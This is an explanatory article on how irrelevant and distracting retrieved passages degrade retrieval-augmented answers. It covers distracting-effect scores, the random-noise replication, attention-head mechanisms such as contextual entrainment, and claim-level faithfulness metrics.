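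The correlations don't fully support that, because two models can rank passages in the same order and still differ greatly in how often each passage misleads them. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. A written passage explains that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage's distracting effect was at least 0.97 for the three models with 3 billion parameters, between 0.31 and 0.44 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for the one with 70 billion. Falcon-3-3B answered "Smokey and the Bandit II" even though the prompt also contained the relevant passage. It answered correctly when the irrelevant passage was instead about other Willie Nelson songs in films.

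A passage returned by an ordinary search with a reranker had a distracting effect of 1.00 for all seven models. The question asked when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, which was in April 2005. The passage described a later English version, which reached the channel on 29 September 2007. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when the prompt also included the relevant passage. The distracting passage is accurate but describes the wrong version of the series, as a stale function definition describes the wrong version of a function.

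### Stronger searches return more distracting passages

The irrelevant passages that a search ranks highest tend to be the most distracting. In the experiments by Amiraz and colleagues, the average distracting effect fell from the first rank to the twentieth for every search method. Adding a reranker increased the effect among the top results. An irrelevant passage usually ranks highly because it resembles an answer, and if it stays near the top after reranking, the reranker has also scored it highly.

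Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared four search pipelines and likewise found that those that retrieved relevant passages more often also returned more distracting irrelevant ones. With embedding search, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the first ten results.

This is not a reason to prefer a weaker search, because a stronger one also brings more relevant passages to the top. In the same study, Qwen2.5-7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly from the first five BM25 results and 59.3% after reranking. With embedding search, reranking raised accuracy only from 68.0% to 68.5%.

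A distractor's position in the prompt also affects how much harm it does. Among five passages, a hard distractor had a distracting effect of 36–44% at the beginning or end and 28–34% in the middle slots. With a relevant passage in the first slot and four weak distractors, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly. A hard distractor in the third slot reduced accuracy to 75.1%, and one in the fifth slot, next to the question, reduced it to 72.9%. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about Java and COBOL code. In prompts of 128,000 tokens, accuracy generally dropped when an irrelevant snippet was at the end.

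In a 2025 study with real search results, Cuconasu and colleagues tried putting the best results in the positions that a model uses most, but no ordering did significantly better than a random shuffle. They attribute this to relevant passages and hard distractors both ranking highly, so that any rule based on rank puts both in the favoured positions.

### What a distractor costs beside the gold passage

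The distracting effect describes a passage on its own, but developers need to know what happens when the correct (gold) passage is also in the prompt. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by adding one weak or one hard distractor to the gold passage, and they averaged the results over both orders.

| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage only (%) | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
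|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

A hard distractor lowered performance by about 6 to 11 points, and a weak one by between 0.5 and about 5. The largest model lost the least, but still lost 5.9 points. These results are the best support for the distracting effect as a measure, because a score computed without the gold passage predicted how much harm a distractor did when the gold passage was present. The researchers also trained models on hard distractors to make the models more resistant.

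Adding more hard distractors does not seem to do much more harm. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) combined one relevant passage with four distractors. Accuracy was 5.1 to 9.1 points lower with four hard distractors than with four weak ones, depending on the model. The gap between one hard distractor and one weak one in the table above is nearly the same, at 4.9 to 8.2 points. The two studies used different methods to choose and grade their questions, so the comparison is approximate.

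Retrieval precision is 1/5 whether the four distractors are weak or hard. Trappolini and colleagues therefore propose a measure of search quality that includes the distracting effect. For *k* retrieved passages, its simpler version is

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{relevant}} u_i \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{irrelevant}} DE_i\right), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

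Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model answers when it sees only the relevant passage *i*. The constant *γ* sets how much distraction counts against relevance, and the researchers found that 1/3 worked well. Suppose a search returns one relevant passage with *u* = 0.9 and four irrelevant ones. If each irrelevant passage has a distracting effect of 0.1, the score is σ(0.18 − 0.027) = 0.54. If each has an effect of 0.9, the score is σ(0.18 − 0.24) = 0.49. Across five question sets and six models, the measure's correlation with answer accuracy was up to 36% higher than that of traditional measures.

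Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how harm grows with the share of distractors in very long prompts. They kept prompt length fixed, at up to 128,000 tokens, and combined one gold passage with a mixture of hard distractors and either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler sentence. They defined hard distractors as BM25 results that were on topic but did not contain the answer, so these passages did not necessarily have a high distracting effect.

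For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions with the filler sentence, raising the share of hard distractors from zero to 10% caused 58% of the total accuracy loss. It would have caused only 10% if every hard distractor did equal harm. In most other combinations of model, question set and length, the first hard distractors also caused a disproportionate share of the loss. The researchers attribute this pattern to how models distribute attention over a prompt.

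They also removed passages step by step from prompts that already held many hard distractors. As the prompt shrank from 131,000 tokens to 47,000, removing hard distractors helped no more than removing random passages. Most of the gain came from the shorter prompt. A clear difference appeared only at 27,000 tokens, when one version had almost no hard distractors left and the other had little else. Random passages may therefore do harm in large numbers, even if each one does little.

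### Do random passages help?

The best-known claim about random passages is that they improve answers. Cuconasu and colleagues reported in *The Power of Noise* that adding random documents raised accuracy by up to 35%. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how well models understand documents, still cites the paper for the point that some off-topic documents can help. But three 2025 papers that share authors with the original describe its result more cautiously, saying only that random passages did not harm the answers.

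The original experiments used four small open models: Llama 2, Falcon, MPT and Phi-2. The prompt instructed the model to extract an answer of at most five tokens, or to write "NO-RES" if no document contained one. Every output was cut off after 15 tokens and counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

With the gold passage next to the question, a single distracting passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 42.8%. One random passage lowered it to 48.6%, but accuracy recovered with more of them and reached 58.6% with fourteen. MPT's accuracy rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages, while Falcon's never improved. Llama 2's accuracy fell below 40% when the gold passage came first, with the random passages between it and the question.

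The 35% figure comes from another test, in which the researchers added random passages to ordinary search results without making sure the gold passage was present. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with four retrieved passages. Adding fifteen random passages raised this to 25.3%, a relative gain of about 35% but only about 7 percentage points. Reddit posts worked better than Wikipedia passages, and meaningless strings of random words also helped. The researchers suggested that random text might keep the model's attention from becoming too concentrated, but they did not claim to have settled the cause.

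Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2026 and obtained nearly the same results with the original set-up. They then gave the same prompt to four newer models. Mistral, Falcon 3 and Qwen2.5 lost accuracy as random passages were added to the gold passage. Llama 3 seemed to benefit, with its accuracy rising from 14.62% with the gold passage alone to 68.72% with twelve random passages added.

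The starting score was low mainly because Llama 3 often failed to produce an answer. In 73.6% of its outputs, it wrote placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a repeat of the instruction to extract at most five tokens. Of these outputs, 98.5% were wrong, so they account for about 72 of the 85 wrong answers in every hundred questions. The failures became rarer as random passages were added, which made the passages look useful. Why they became rarer is less clear, but the faulty instruction may have had less influence once thousands of words separated it from the answer.

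The researchers repaired the set-up in three steps. First they added a chat template, which wraps the prompt in the markers a chat model learned to expect around a user's message. Then they raised the output limit from 15 tokens to 100. Finally they replaced the instruction with one without the five-token limit or the "NO-RES" option. The table gives accuracy with the gold passage alone and with fourteen random passages added.

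| Set-up | Llama 2, gold only (%) | Llama 2, 14 random (%) | Llama 3, gold only (%) | Llama 3, 14 random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and limit | 60.91 | 61.03 | 14.62 | 67.93 |
| Chat template added | 9.10 | 22.87 | 67.53 | 35.15 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.67 | 68.93 | 77.74 | 80.77 |
| New instruction | 81.31 | 78.93 | 87.03 | 85.08 |

In the repaired set-up, random passages lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 87.03% to 85.08%. Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon 3 also lost between one and three points, and Qwen2.5's accuracy hardly changed.

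The intermediate steps show how easily the set-up can determine the conclusion. With the chat template and the 15-token limit, random passages seemed to halve Llama 3's accuracy, but the main cause was again the format. The model often began with a phrase such as "The answer can be found in Document" and reached the limit before giving the answer. This happened more often when the prompt contained random passages.

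Mazuryk and colleagues also tested whether the effect came from compressing the models to 4-bit numbers, as the original study had done to save memory, and concluded that it did not. Their figures support this for MPT, whose score at higher precision still rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages. But Llama 2's small gain largely disappeared. It scored 60.9% with the gold passage alone and, in two separate tests, 53.6% and 61.0% with fourteen random passages.

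A few gains remained after the repairs. Llama 2 and Llama 3 still improved with random passages when they had the chat template and the 100-token limit but kept the old instruction. The researchers warn against reading much into this, because the gold-only condition was still at a disadvantage. About half of Llama 2's wrong answers in that condition contained "NO-RES" even though the answer was in the prompt. Qwen2.5's gain is harder to dismiss. It rose from 76.13% to 78.35% with random passages when a differently worded instruction asked for a short answer and allowed the model to say that it was unsure. No other model showed a comparable gain with that wording, and Llama 2 lost about five points.

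Mazuryk and colleagues also reproduced the test behind the 35% figure with the original prompt but did not repeat it with the new one. The same fault may well explain the gain. At least one of the four retrieved passages contained the answer for 47.8% of questions, but Llama 2 answered only 18.7% correctly. Badly formed outputs and needless refusals could account for much of that gap, but distracting passages could account for some of it too, and no one has yet separated the two causes.

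Experiments on newer models give no sign that random text helps. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, on eleven benchmarks covering retrieval, reasoning, tool use and alignment. Adding a random document did not raise any of the 77 scores. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average fell by 9.0% with random documents and by 38.3% with distractors that another model had written to resemble the task. On MultihopRAG, whose questions need evidence from several documents, its score fell from 84 to 81 with random documents and to 33 with the written distractors.

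Random text sometimes did more harm than written distractors. On the same questions, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 70 to 41 with random documents but only to 63.3 with the written distractors.

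## What irrelevant text does inside the model

Random documents lowered the scores of several reasoning models, even though such documents contain no plausible wrong answer to copy. To find out why, researchers have studied smaller open models, whose internal values they can record and change.

### How a word in the prompt gains probability

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

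$$P(t)=\frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

where *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the logit of token *t* and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose the developer's assistant has written `fetch_with_retry(url,` and only two continuations are possible, each a single token. The correct name, `max_attempts`, has a logit of 5, and the old name, `retries`, has a logit of 0. The old name's probability is 1/(e⁵ + 1), or 0.7%. If irrelevant text in the prompt raises the old name's logit to 3, its probability becomes e³/(e⁵ + e³), or 11.9%. The correct name's probability drops from 99.3% to 88.1%, even though its logit is still 5. If the irrelevant text also lowered the correct name's logit to 4, the old name's probability would reach 26.9%.

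Each token in the prompt has an internal state, a vector that every layer of the model updates. The last token's final state determines the logits for the first token of the answer. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each token up to the current position, mixes information from those tokens' states in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's state. The weights add up to 1, so a head that gives more weight to a retrieved passage leaves less for the question.

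### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues found in *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) that models give a higher probability to almost any token that has already appeared in the prompt, relevant or not. They named this tendency contextual entrainment. They put a short context before a factual question, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, and tracked the probability of one token from the context.

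| Type of context | Example | Token tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

The related statement resembles a distracting passage. The irrelevant statement and the random word are closer to random passages. The researchers tested five models, GPT-2 XL and four from the Llama family, and the tracked token gained in every one. Its probability usually started between 0.001% and 0.1% and rose by a factor of 10 to 100. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B, before and after the researchers added the context:

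| Context | Logit of the tracked token | Probability of the tracked token (%) | Logit of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.48 → 3 | 16.72 → 17.47 |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008 → 0.25 | 16.68 → 15.45 |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03 → 0.35 | 16.69 → 15.52 |

Niu and colleagues call the effect mechanistic because meaning can't explain why "Promotion" becomes a likelier answer to a question about fruit. But meaning does change the effect's strength. A false statement, such as "Japan is in Africa" before a question about Greece, increased its token's likelihood more than a true statement did. The false statement did not contradict the correct answer, because it was about a different subject from the question.

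A token that starts at a probability of 0.001% is still very unlikely after a hundredfold rise, at 0.1%. On questions about capital cities, related context moved the tracked token from an average rank of about 1,757 in the vocabulary to about 38, while the correct token stayed in first place. Entrainment is more likely to change an answer when two candidates are already close in probability, as they may be when a model has to name an argument of a private function it has never seen.

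Related context can also help. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but when the prompt followed a sentence about Russians speaking Russian, the top completions included "Spanish". In the averages above, related context also raised the correct token's logit, while irrelevant and random context lowered it.

### Switching off attention heads

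To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads an on-off switch and trained the switches by gradient descent. An on-off switch has no gradient, so the method treats each one as a value that varies smoothly between off and on when calculating how to adjust it. The training rewarded a larger gap between the correct token and the tracked token, and penalised the use of many heads. The researchers ran it separately for each kind of fact.

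The search chose 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total, for capital cities, and about 3% to 10% for most other kinds of fact. On capitals that the search had not used, the correct token's logit was 10.76 above the tracked token's without context and 7.69 above it with context. Switching off the 36 heads widened the gap to 13.20, which is causal evidence that they contribute to entrainment. This gap is wider than the one without context, so the intervention did more than undo the distraction. That is unsurprising, because the training rewarded the widest possible gap and not a return to the original output.

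The measured side effects depend on how strictly answers are scored. Accuracy on simple arithmetic, spelling and translation tasks fell by at most about 3 points when an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's three or ten most likely tokens. When only the most likely token counted, accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell from 72% to 54.5%, while accuracy on national languages rose from 37% to 60.3%. The researchers consider this stricter measure too unstable to use because many of the questions have several acceptable answers.

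Induction heads, a better-known copying mechanism than entrainment, complete repeated sequences. If a prompt contains *A B* and later *A* again, they raise the probability of *B*. If the prompt contains an old call `fetch_with_retry(url, retries=5)`, they make `retries` more likely once the model writes `fetch_with_retry(url,` again. Entrainment needs no repeated beginning, so `retries` would become somewhat more likely even if it had appeared only in a changelog. A stale definition probably triggers both mechanisms.

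The same heads can do both kinds of copying, though. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, selected heads that copy tokens from the context, then changed the prompt so that the copied token no longer followed a repeated beginning. These heads kept 7–26% of their direct contribution to that token's logit, while heads chosen for induction kept at most 4%. Most of the first group's copying therefore relied on a repeated pattern, but some did not.

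Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own entrainment heads, which would make the heads hard to use against retrieval noise because one prompt can mix many kinds of content. In their experiments, however, switching off the heads for capitals worked almost as well for largest cities as switching off the heads found for that task, though it worked much less well for company headquarters. Five runs of the search on capitals selected between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32–55% of their combined heads. Some of the difference between tasks may therefore have come from the search itself.

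Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly with 19 kinds of relation, from capitals to the parts of objects. They measured how much of the damage an intervention repaired:

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{off}}-M_{\text{context}}}{M_{\text{clean}}-M_{\text{context}}}.$$

*M* is the correct token's logit minus the distracting token's logit. The subscripts stand for the prompt with context and the heads turned off, the same prompt with all heads on, and the prompt without context. A value of 1 means full repair. For capitals, the figures above give (13.20 − 7.69)/(10.76 − 7.69) = 1.8.

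One set of 80 heads, found by searching all the relations together, averaged 1.46, compared with 1.40 for sets of the same size found separately for each relation. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate sets. Heads that the separate searches rarely chose averaged 0.08, and random heads had no useful effect. The shared set also did less damage when the prompt contained no distraction. A set found for one relation still worked best on that relation and next best on similar ones. Zheng and Shi repeated the main experiments on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but they kept only cases in which the context had clearly weakened the correct answer, and every answer was a single token.

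### Whole sentences

A coding assistant can copy an entire call or a line of documentation. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model was to repeat a whole sentence *c* if that sentence stood before the question *q*:

$$E=\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\Big[\log P(c_i\mid c,q,c_{<i})-\log P(c_i\mid q,c_{<i})\Big].$$

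Here *c<sub>i</sub>* is the sentence's *i*-th token, and *c<sub><i</sub>* is the tokens before it. The study tested 26 models from seven families on factual and opinion questions. Sentences became more likely when they appeared in the prompt, even if they were false. Induction heads may explain some of this effect, because once a model begins to repeat a sentence, they can copy the rest from the prompt.

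On six of the models, Liu and Chu trained a separate set of switches for each of 16 kinds of fact. They then selected the heads that at least half of the sets turned off, 2–4% of each model's heads. They also measured the accuracy of the models' own answers with and without a true but irrelevant statement in the prompt.

| Heads switched off | Entrainment *E* | Accuracy with the statement (%) | Change in accuracy without it (points) |
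|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 60.7 | – |
| Same number, chosen at random | 2.01 | 58.8 | −4.1 |
| Shared across kinds of fact | 1.11 | 64.5 | −2.3 |
| Specific to each kind of fact | 0.05 | 62.1 | −6.8 |

An *E* of 2.02 means that each token of the sentence became about 7.5 times as likely, in geometric mean. Switching off the shared heads roughly halved *E*, while switching off random heads left it unchanged. The irrelevant statement had lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the shared heads restored only 3.8 of them. Switching off the specific sets removed nearly all the entrainment but restored only 1.4 points, perhaps because it also damaged ordinary recall. Entrainment therefore seems to explain only part of the harm, or else these heads also help the model answer correctly.

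Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced the loss of accuracy but did not eliminate it. A false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France", lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 22.4% and that of the tuned version from 79.2% to 55.3%.

### Do larger models resist better?

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of model size on distraction depends on whether the context is meaningful. The researchers compared seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. For each type of context, they fitted a power law, *E*(*N*) = *aN<sup>b</sup>*, to the rise in the distracting token's logit, where *N* is the number of parameters. A negative *b* means that larger models are less affected.

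False answers to the question, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" before a question about Germany's capital, had less effect on larger models (*b* = −0.33). They raised the wrong token's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model and by 2.30 in the largest. A random word had more effect on larger models (*b* = +0.22), with the rise growing from 0.82 to 1.97. Each doubling in size thus reduced the effect of a false answer by about 20% and increased that of a random word by about 16%. True statements on a related topic also lost influence with size (*b* = −0.14), while irrelevant statements gained some (*b* = +0.09). The Pythia models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

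The largest model was still slightly more affected by false answers than by random words. Related statements were less of a problem in larger models partly because they also helped the correct answer more. They raised the distracting token's logit by 5.71 more than the correct token's in the smallest model, but by only 0.55 more in the largest. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they know, and that a random word makes no claim to filter out. They did not look inside the models to test this.

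Liu and Chu compared 20 models from four newer families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Like the earlier study, they found that true, related statements have less pull on larger models, although the decline was modest. In the Qwen3 family, the effect of an opinion statement fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. The two studies' results differ for false statements, whose pull rose slightly with size in the newer models. Both studies used false statements about the subject of the question, so the type of falsehood does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that one study scored a single wrong token and the other a whole sentence, which also contains harmless words such as "is part of". The studies also tested different model families.

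Liu and Chu did not test random words, so their results neither support nor contradict the random-word half of the split. They found that context on a similar topic raised the probability of sentences that were not in the prompt, and more so in larger models. A larger model may therefore repeat a distracting passage less often but pick up more of its topic or style. Neither study included models as large as today's strongest, and a power law fitted to models of up to 13 billion parameters is weak evidence about them.

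### Why the correct answer loses support

In Llama-3.1-8B, an irrelevant statement or a random word lowered the correct token's logit by about 1.2 on average. Competition from context tokens can't explain this drop, because it can lower the correct token's probability but not its logit.

*The Intrusion Pathway* examines this second loss. In its running example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. The researchers looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant text and also gave less direct support to the correct token, which they call intrusion heads. None of the twenty highest-scoring intrusion heads was in the set of entrainment heads used for comparison.

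They split each head's output at the last position into two parts, *o* = *P* + *U*, where *P* comes from the irrelevant text and *U* from everything else, mainly the question. *P* favoured words related to computers but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The correct token lost support because *U* became weaker, meaning that these heads passed on less information from the question.

This breakdown is a correlation, because it shows where support fell without changing anything. To test the heads' role, the researchers blocked about ten of them, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the context from the last position. The head's weights must still add up to 1, so the blocked share moves to the remaining tokens, and the output becomes approximately

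$$o_{\text{blocked}}=\frac{U}{1-a},$$

where *a* is the share of attention that the context had received. If *a* was 0.4, the contribution from the question grows by two thirds.

Blocking these heads recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost when irrelevant text was added to four tasks. Two tasks used arithmetic word problems and one used medical questions. The fourth, HotpotQA, is the most similar to retrieval-augmented generation because it mixes two useful passages with irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs. It had the smallest recovery, at 48.5%. The researchers chose the heads once, using simple facts, and blocked the same ones in all four tasks.

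A more drastic intervention replaced the whole internal state at the last position, in one layer, with the state from a prompt without the noise. It recovered 97.6% on average, so most of the damage passes through that state. It has no practical use, because anyone with the clean prompt would not need the repair. Blocking twenty heads instead of ten, including some that also attend to useful evidence, lowered the recovery to 30.5%. Blocking also requires someone to mark which tokens are context, and it does not determine whether a passage is relevant. Irrelevant text does not always cause a loss. One kind of short irrelevant statement raised the correct token's logit in Qwen2.5-7B by an average of 0.5.

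### Representation drift and abstention

The work on heads used short prompts and mostly base models, without instruction tuning. Yeh and Li studied ordinary retrieved passages and the instruction-tuned models that people use. They measured representation drift by comparing the last prompt token's final-layer state with and without a passage. For each of three models, they took 200 questions from each of four datasets and labelled a question easy if the model could answer it correctly without a passage.

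Random passages moved the state most, often further than distracting ones, and relevant passages moved it little. The researchers had expected the opposite, because relevant passages bring new information. The models were also much more likely to abstain when the state had moved far. The table gives the results for Gemma3-27B on easy questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

| Passage | Base model: correct (%) | Base model: abstained (%) | Tuned model: correct (%) | Tuned model: wrong (%) | Tuned model: abstained (%) |
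|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4 | 3.4 | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Distracting | 79.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Random | 89.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |

With a random passage in the prompt, the tuned model correctly answered only 1.7% of the questions it could answer without a passage. The base model still answered 89.4%, and its internal state hardly drifted. Instruction tuning seems to have trained the model to decline when the passage lacks the answer, even when it could answer from training. The effect was weaker in Llama4-17B, whose tuned version still answered 34.6% of easy TriviaQA questions with a distracting passage and 38.7% with a random one.

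Whether abstention is a fault depends on the question. On hard TriviaQA questions, which Gemma3-27B could not answer unaided, the base model gave a wrong answer 65.4% of the time with a random passage, and the tuned model 1.9%. A developer asking about a private function is better off with "the passages don't say" than with an invented argument, but the same reply to a question about Python's standard library would be a nuisance. The distracting effect treats every abstention as correct, so it would give these random passages a score near zero even though they made the tuned model abstain on almost every question it could otherwise answer.

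Yeh and Li chose which passages went into the prompt, so their experiment shows that random passages cause both drift and abstention. It does not show that drift causes abstention, because they never changed the model's final-layer state directly. That state determines the first word of the reply, and a model about to write "The passage does not" needs a different state from one about to write a name. The drift may therefore only reflect that the model is about to abstain, which would also explain why the base model, which rarely abstained, showed so little drift.

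In prompts with four passages, a single relevant one kept the state close to its position with that passage alone, whether the other three were distracting or random. Yeh and Li also trained simple classifiers to tell the relevant-only states from those with distracting passages added. On three of the four datasets, the classifiers were right only 46–74% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions called StrategyQA, they were right 98% of the time for Gemma3-27B and 93% for Llama4-17B.

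Distracting passages lowered accuracy even when the model's internal state stayed steady. Yeh and Li suggest that retrieving more passages is safe if at least one is likely to be relevant, and they tested this with all 20 search results. Gemma3-27B improved from 79.8% to 89.2% on easy Natural Questions items but fell from 62.1% to 53.5% on hard ones, the ones that need retrieval.

Differences between layers may help explain why distracting passages are harder to handle. In Llama4-17B, the states for random passages had separated from the rest by layer 23. The states for relevant and distracting passages overlapped until about layer 35 and never separated completely. In the last layers, the states for relevant passages moved back towards the state without any passage. Yeh and Li take this to mean that parametric knowledge dominates in those layers, which would explain why retrieval helps less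 with hard questions. Again, the states could also have converged because the model was about to write the same word in both cases.

### No direct tests on code

None of these experiments used code. They tested facts, opinions, arithmetic and questions about prose, and Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues list code among the areas their results do not cover. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) considers a related conflict in code generation, between updated API documentation in the prompt and what a model learned in training, but does not trace it to particular heads.

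Weng and colleagues found that a model given only a stale definition usually wrote the old call. Entrainment and induction together would produce this error, but so would a model that reasonably relied on the only definition it was given, so the result does not identify the cause. A better test would put the current and stale definitions in the same prompt and check whether switching off the shared entrainment heads makes the old argument less likely.

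Even if that worked, the intervention might be riskier for code than for facts, because correct code often repeats names from the prompt, such as `fetch_with_retry` and `max_attempts`, which usually span several tokens. Heads that help a model copy `retries` may also help it copy `max_attempts`.

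## Retrieval precision and the faithfulness of answers

A developer sees the finished answer, not the changes inside the model. To determine how retrieval noise affected the answer, an evaluator has to compare it with both the retrieved passages and a reference answer known to be correct, because it can agree with one and contradict the other.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be partly right, so several evaluation tools score each claim separately. *Faithfulness*, in the documentation for Ragas, a software library for testing RAG systems, describes three steps: list the claims in the answer, check whether each follows from the retrieved passages, and divide the number of supported claims by the total. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) also checks each claim against the reference answer, which lets it trace errors to their source.

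Let *A* be the set of claims in the answer. *S* contains the claims in *A* that at least one retrieved passage supports, and *T* contains those that the reference supports. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{|S|}{|A|},\qquad \text{correctness}=\frac{|T|}{|A|},\qquad \text{noise sensitivity}=\frac{|S\setminus T|}{|A|}.$$

Noise sensitivity is the share of an answer's claims that are wrong but supported by a retrieved passage. Ru and colleagues report it separately for relevant passages, which support at least one claim in the reference answer, and irrelevant ones. A wrong claim that no passage supports counts as a hallucination. Ru and colleagues call the correctness of claims "precision", which is easy to confuse with retrieval precision.

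For the developer who wants `fetch_with_retry` to give up after three attempts, the reference answer contains two claims: `max_attempts` sets the limit, and the caller has to pass it by name. The search returns the current definition, a test that calls the function with `max_attempts=3`, the stale definition, `upload_with_retry` and `format_invoice_date`. Only the first two results support a claim in the reference answer, so retrieval precision is 2/5, or 0.4. The assistant's answer contains four claims.

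| Claim in the answer | In the reference? | Passage that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| `max_attempts` sets the limit | Yes | Current definition |
| The caller has to pass it by name | Yes | Current definition |
| `retries` also sets the limit | No | Stale definition |
| The function waits two seconds between attempts | No | None |

Three of the four claims have support, so faithfulness is 0.75. Two are correct, so correctness is 0.5. Of the two wrong claims, one comes from an irrelevant passage, so noise sensitivity is 0.25. The other, about waiting, is a hallucination.

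If the assistant had left out the claim about waiting, faithfulness would have been a perfect 1, and the answer would still have recommended an argument that fails. If it had made only the claim about `retries`, faithfulness would have been 1 and correctness 0. An answer can be faithful to the wrong text. The formulas show why:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|A|}+\text{noise sensitivity}.$$

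A wrong claim copied from a passage raises faithfulness exactly as much as a correct one does.

Small differences in definition can change these scores. The formula in Ragas' *Noise sensitivity* divides all incorrect claims by all claims, which would give 0.5 in this case, although the accompanying instructions include checking whether each claim comes from the retrieved passages. Ragas also counts a claim as incorrect whenever the reference does not support it, so a true detail that the reference leaves out counts as an error. In an older example, the statement that an Indian insurer contributes to the country's financial stability is marked incorrect because the reference doesn't mention it.

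The reference also determines which passages are relevant. If it included the claim that the function makes five attempts by default, the stale definition, with `retries=5`, would support that claim and count as relevant. Retrieval precision would then rise to 0.6 for the same five passages.

The judge is usually a language model. Ragas' sample code uses GPT-4o-mini, and Ragas also offers a small trained classifier for comparing claims with passages. Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to extract and check claims. In the worked case, the lone asterisk in the Python signature forces callers to pass `max_attempts` by name. A judge that missed this would mark a correct claim as unsupported.

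Ru and colleagues tested their scores by asking annotators to compare 280 pairs of answers, with two annotators for each pair. The correlation between RAGChecker and the annotators' overall preferences was 0.62, compared with 0.70 between the annotators and 0.48 for the best Ragas measure. The annotators rated correctness, completeness and overall quality, so this comparison does not directly validate the scores for faithfulness or noise sensitivity.

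### Better searches can make errors more faithful

Ru and colleagues scored eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. They combined two search methods, BM25 and the embedding model E5-Mistral, with four language models. These are the average results for two of the language models, in percent:

| Measure | GPT-4, BM25 | GPT-4, E5-Mistral | Llama 3 8B, BM25 | Llama 3 8B, E5-Mistral |
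|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | 52.3 | 61.8 | 52.3 | 61.8 |
| Reference claims found in the passages | 74.0 | 83.5 | 74.0 | 83.5 |
| Faithfulness | 87.9 | 92.9 | 88.4 | 92.7 |
| Correctness | 61.0 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 53.8 |
| Noise sensitivity, relevant passages | 26.2 | 28.9 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| Noise sensitivity, irrelevant passages | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Hallucination | 8.7 | 5.7 | 9.8 | 6.6 |

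With GPT-4, the better search raised faithfulness by five points but correctness by only one. About three of the five points came from correct claims that the passages supported, and about two came from wrong claims that the passages also supported. Hallucinations became rarer, but errors traceable to the passages largely replaced them.

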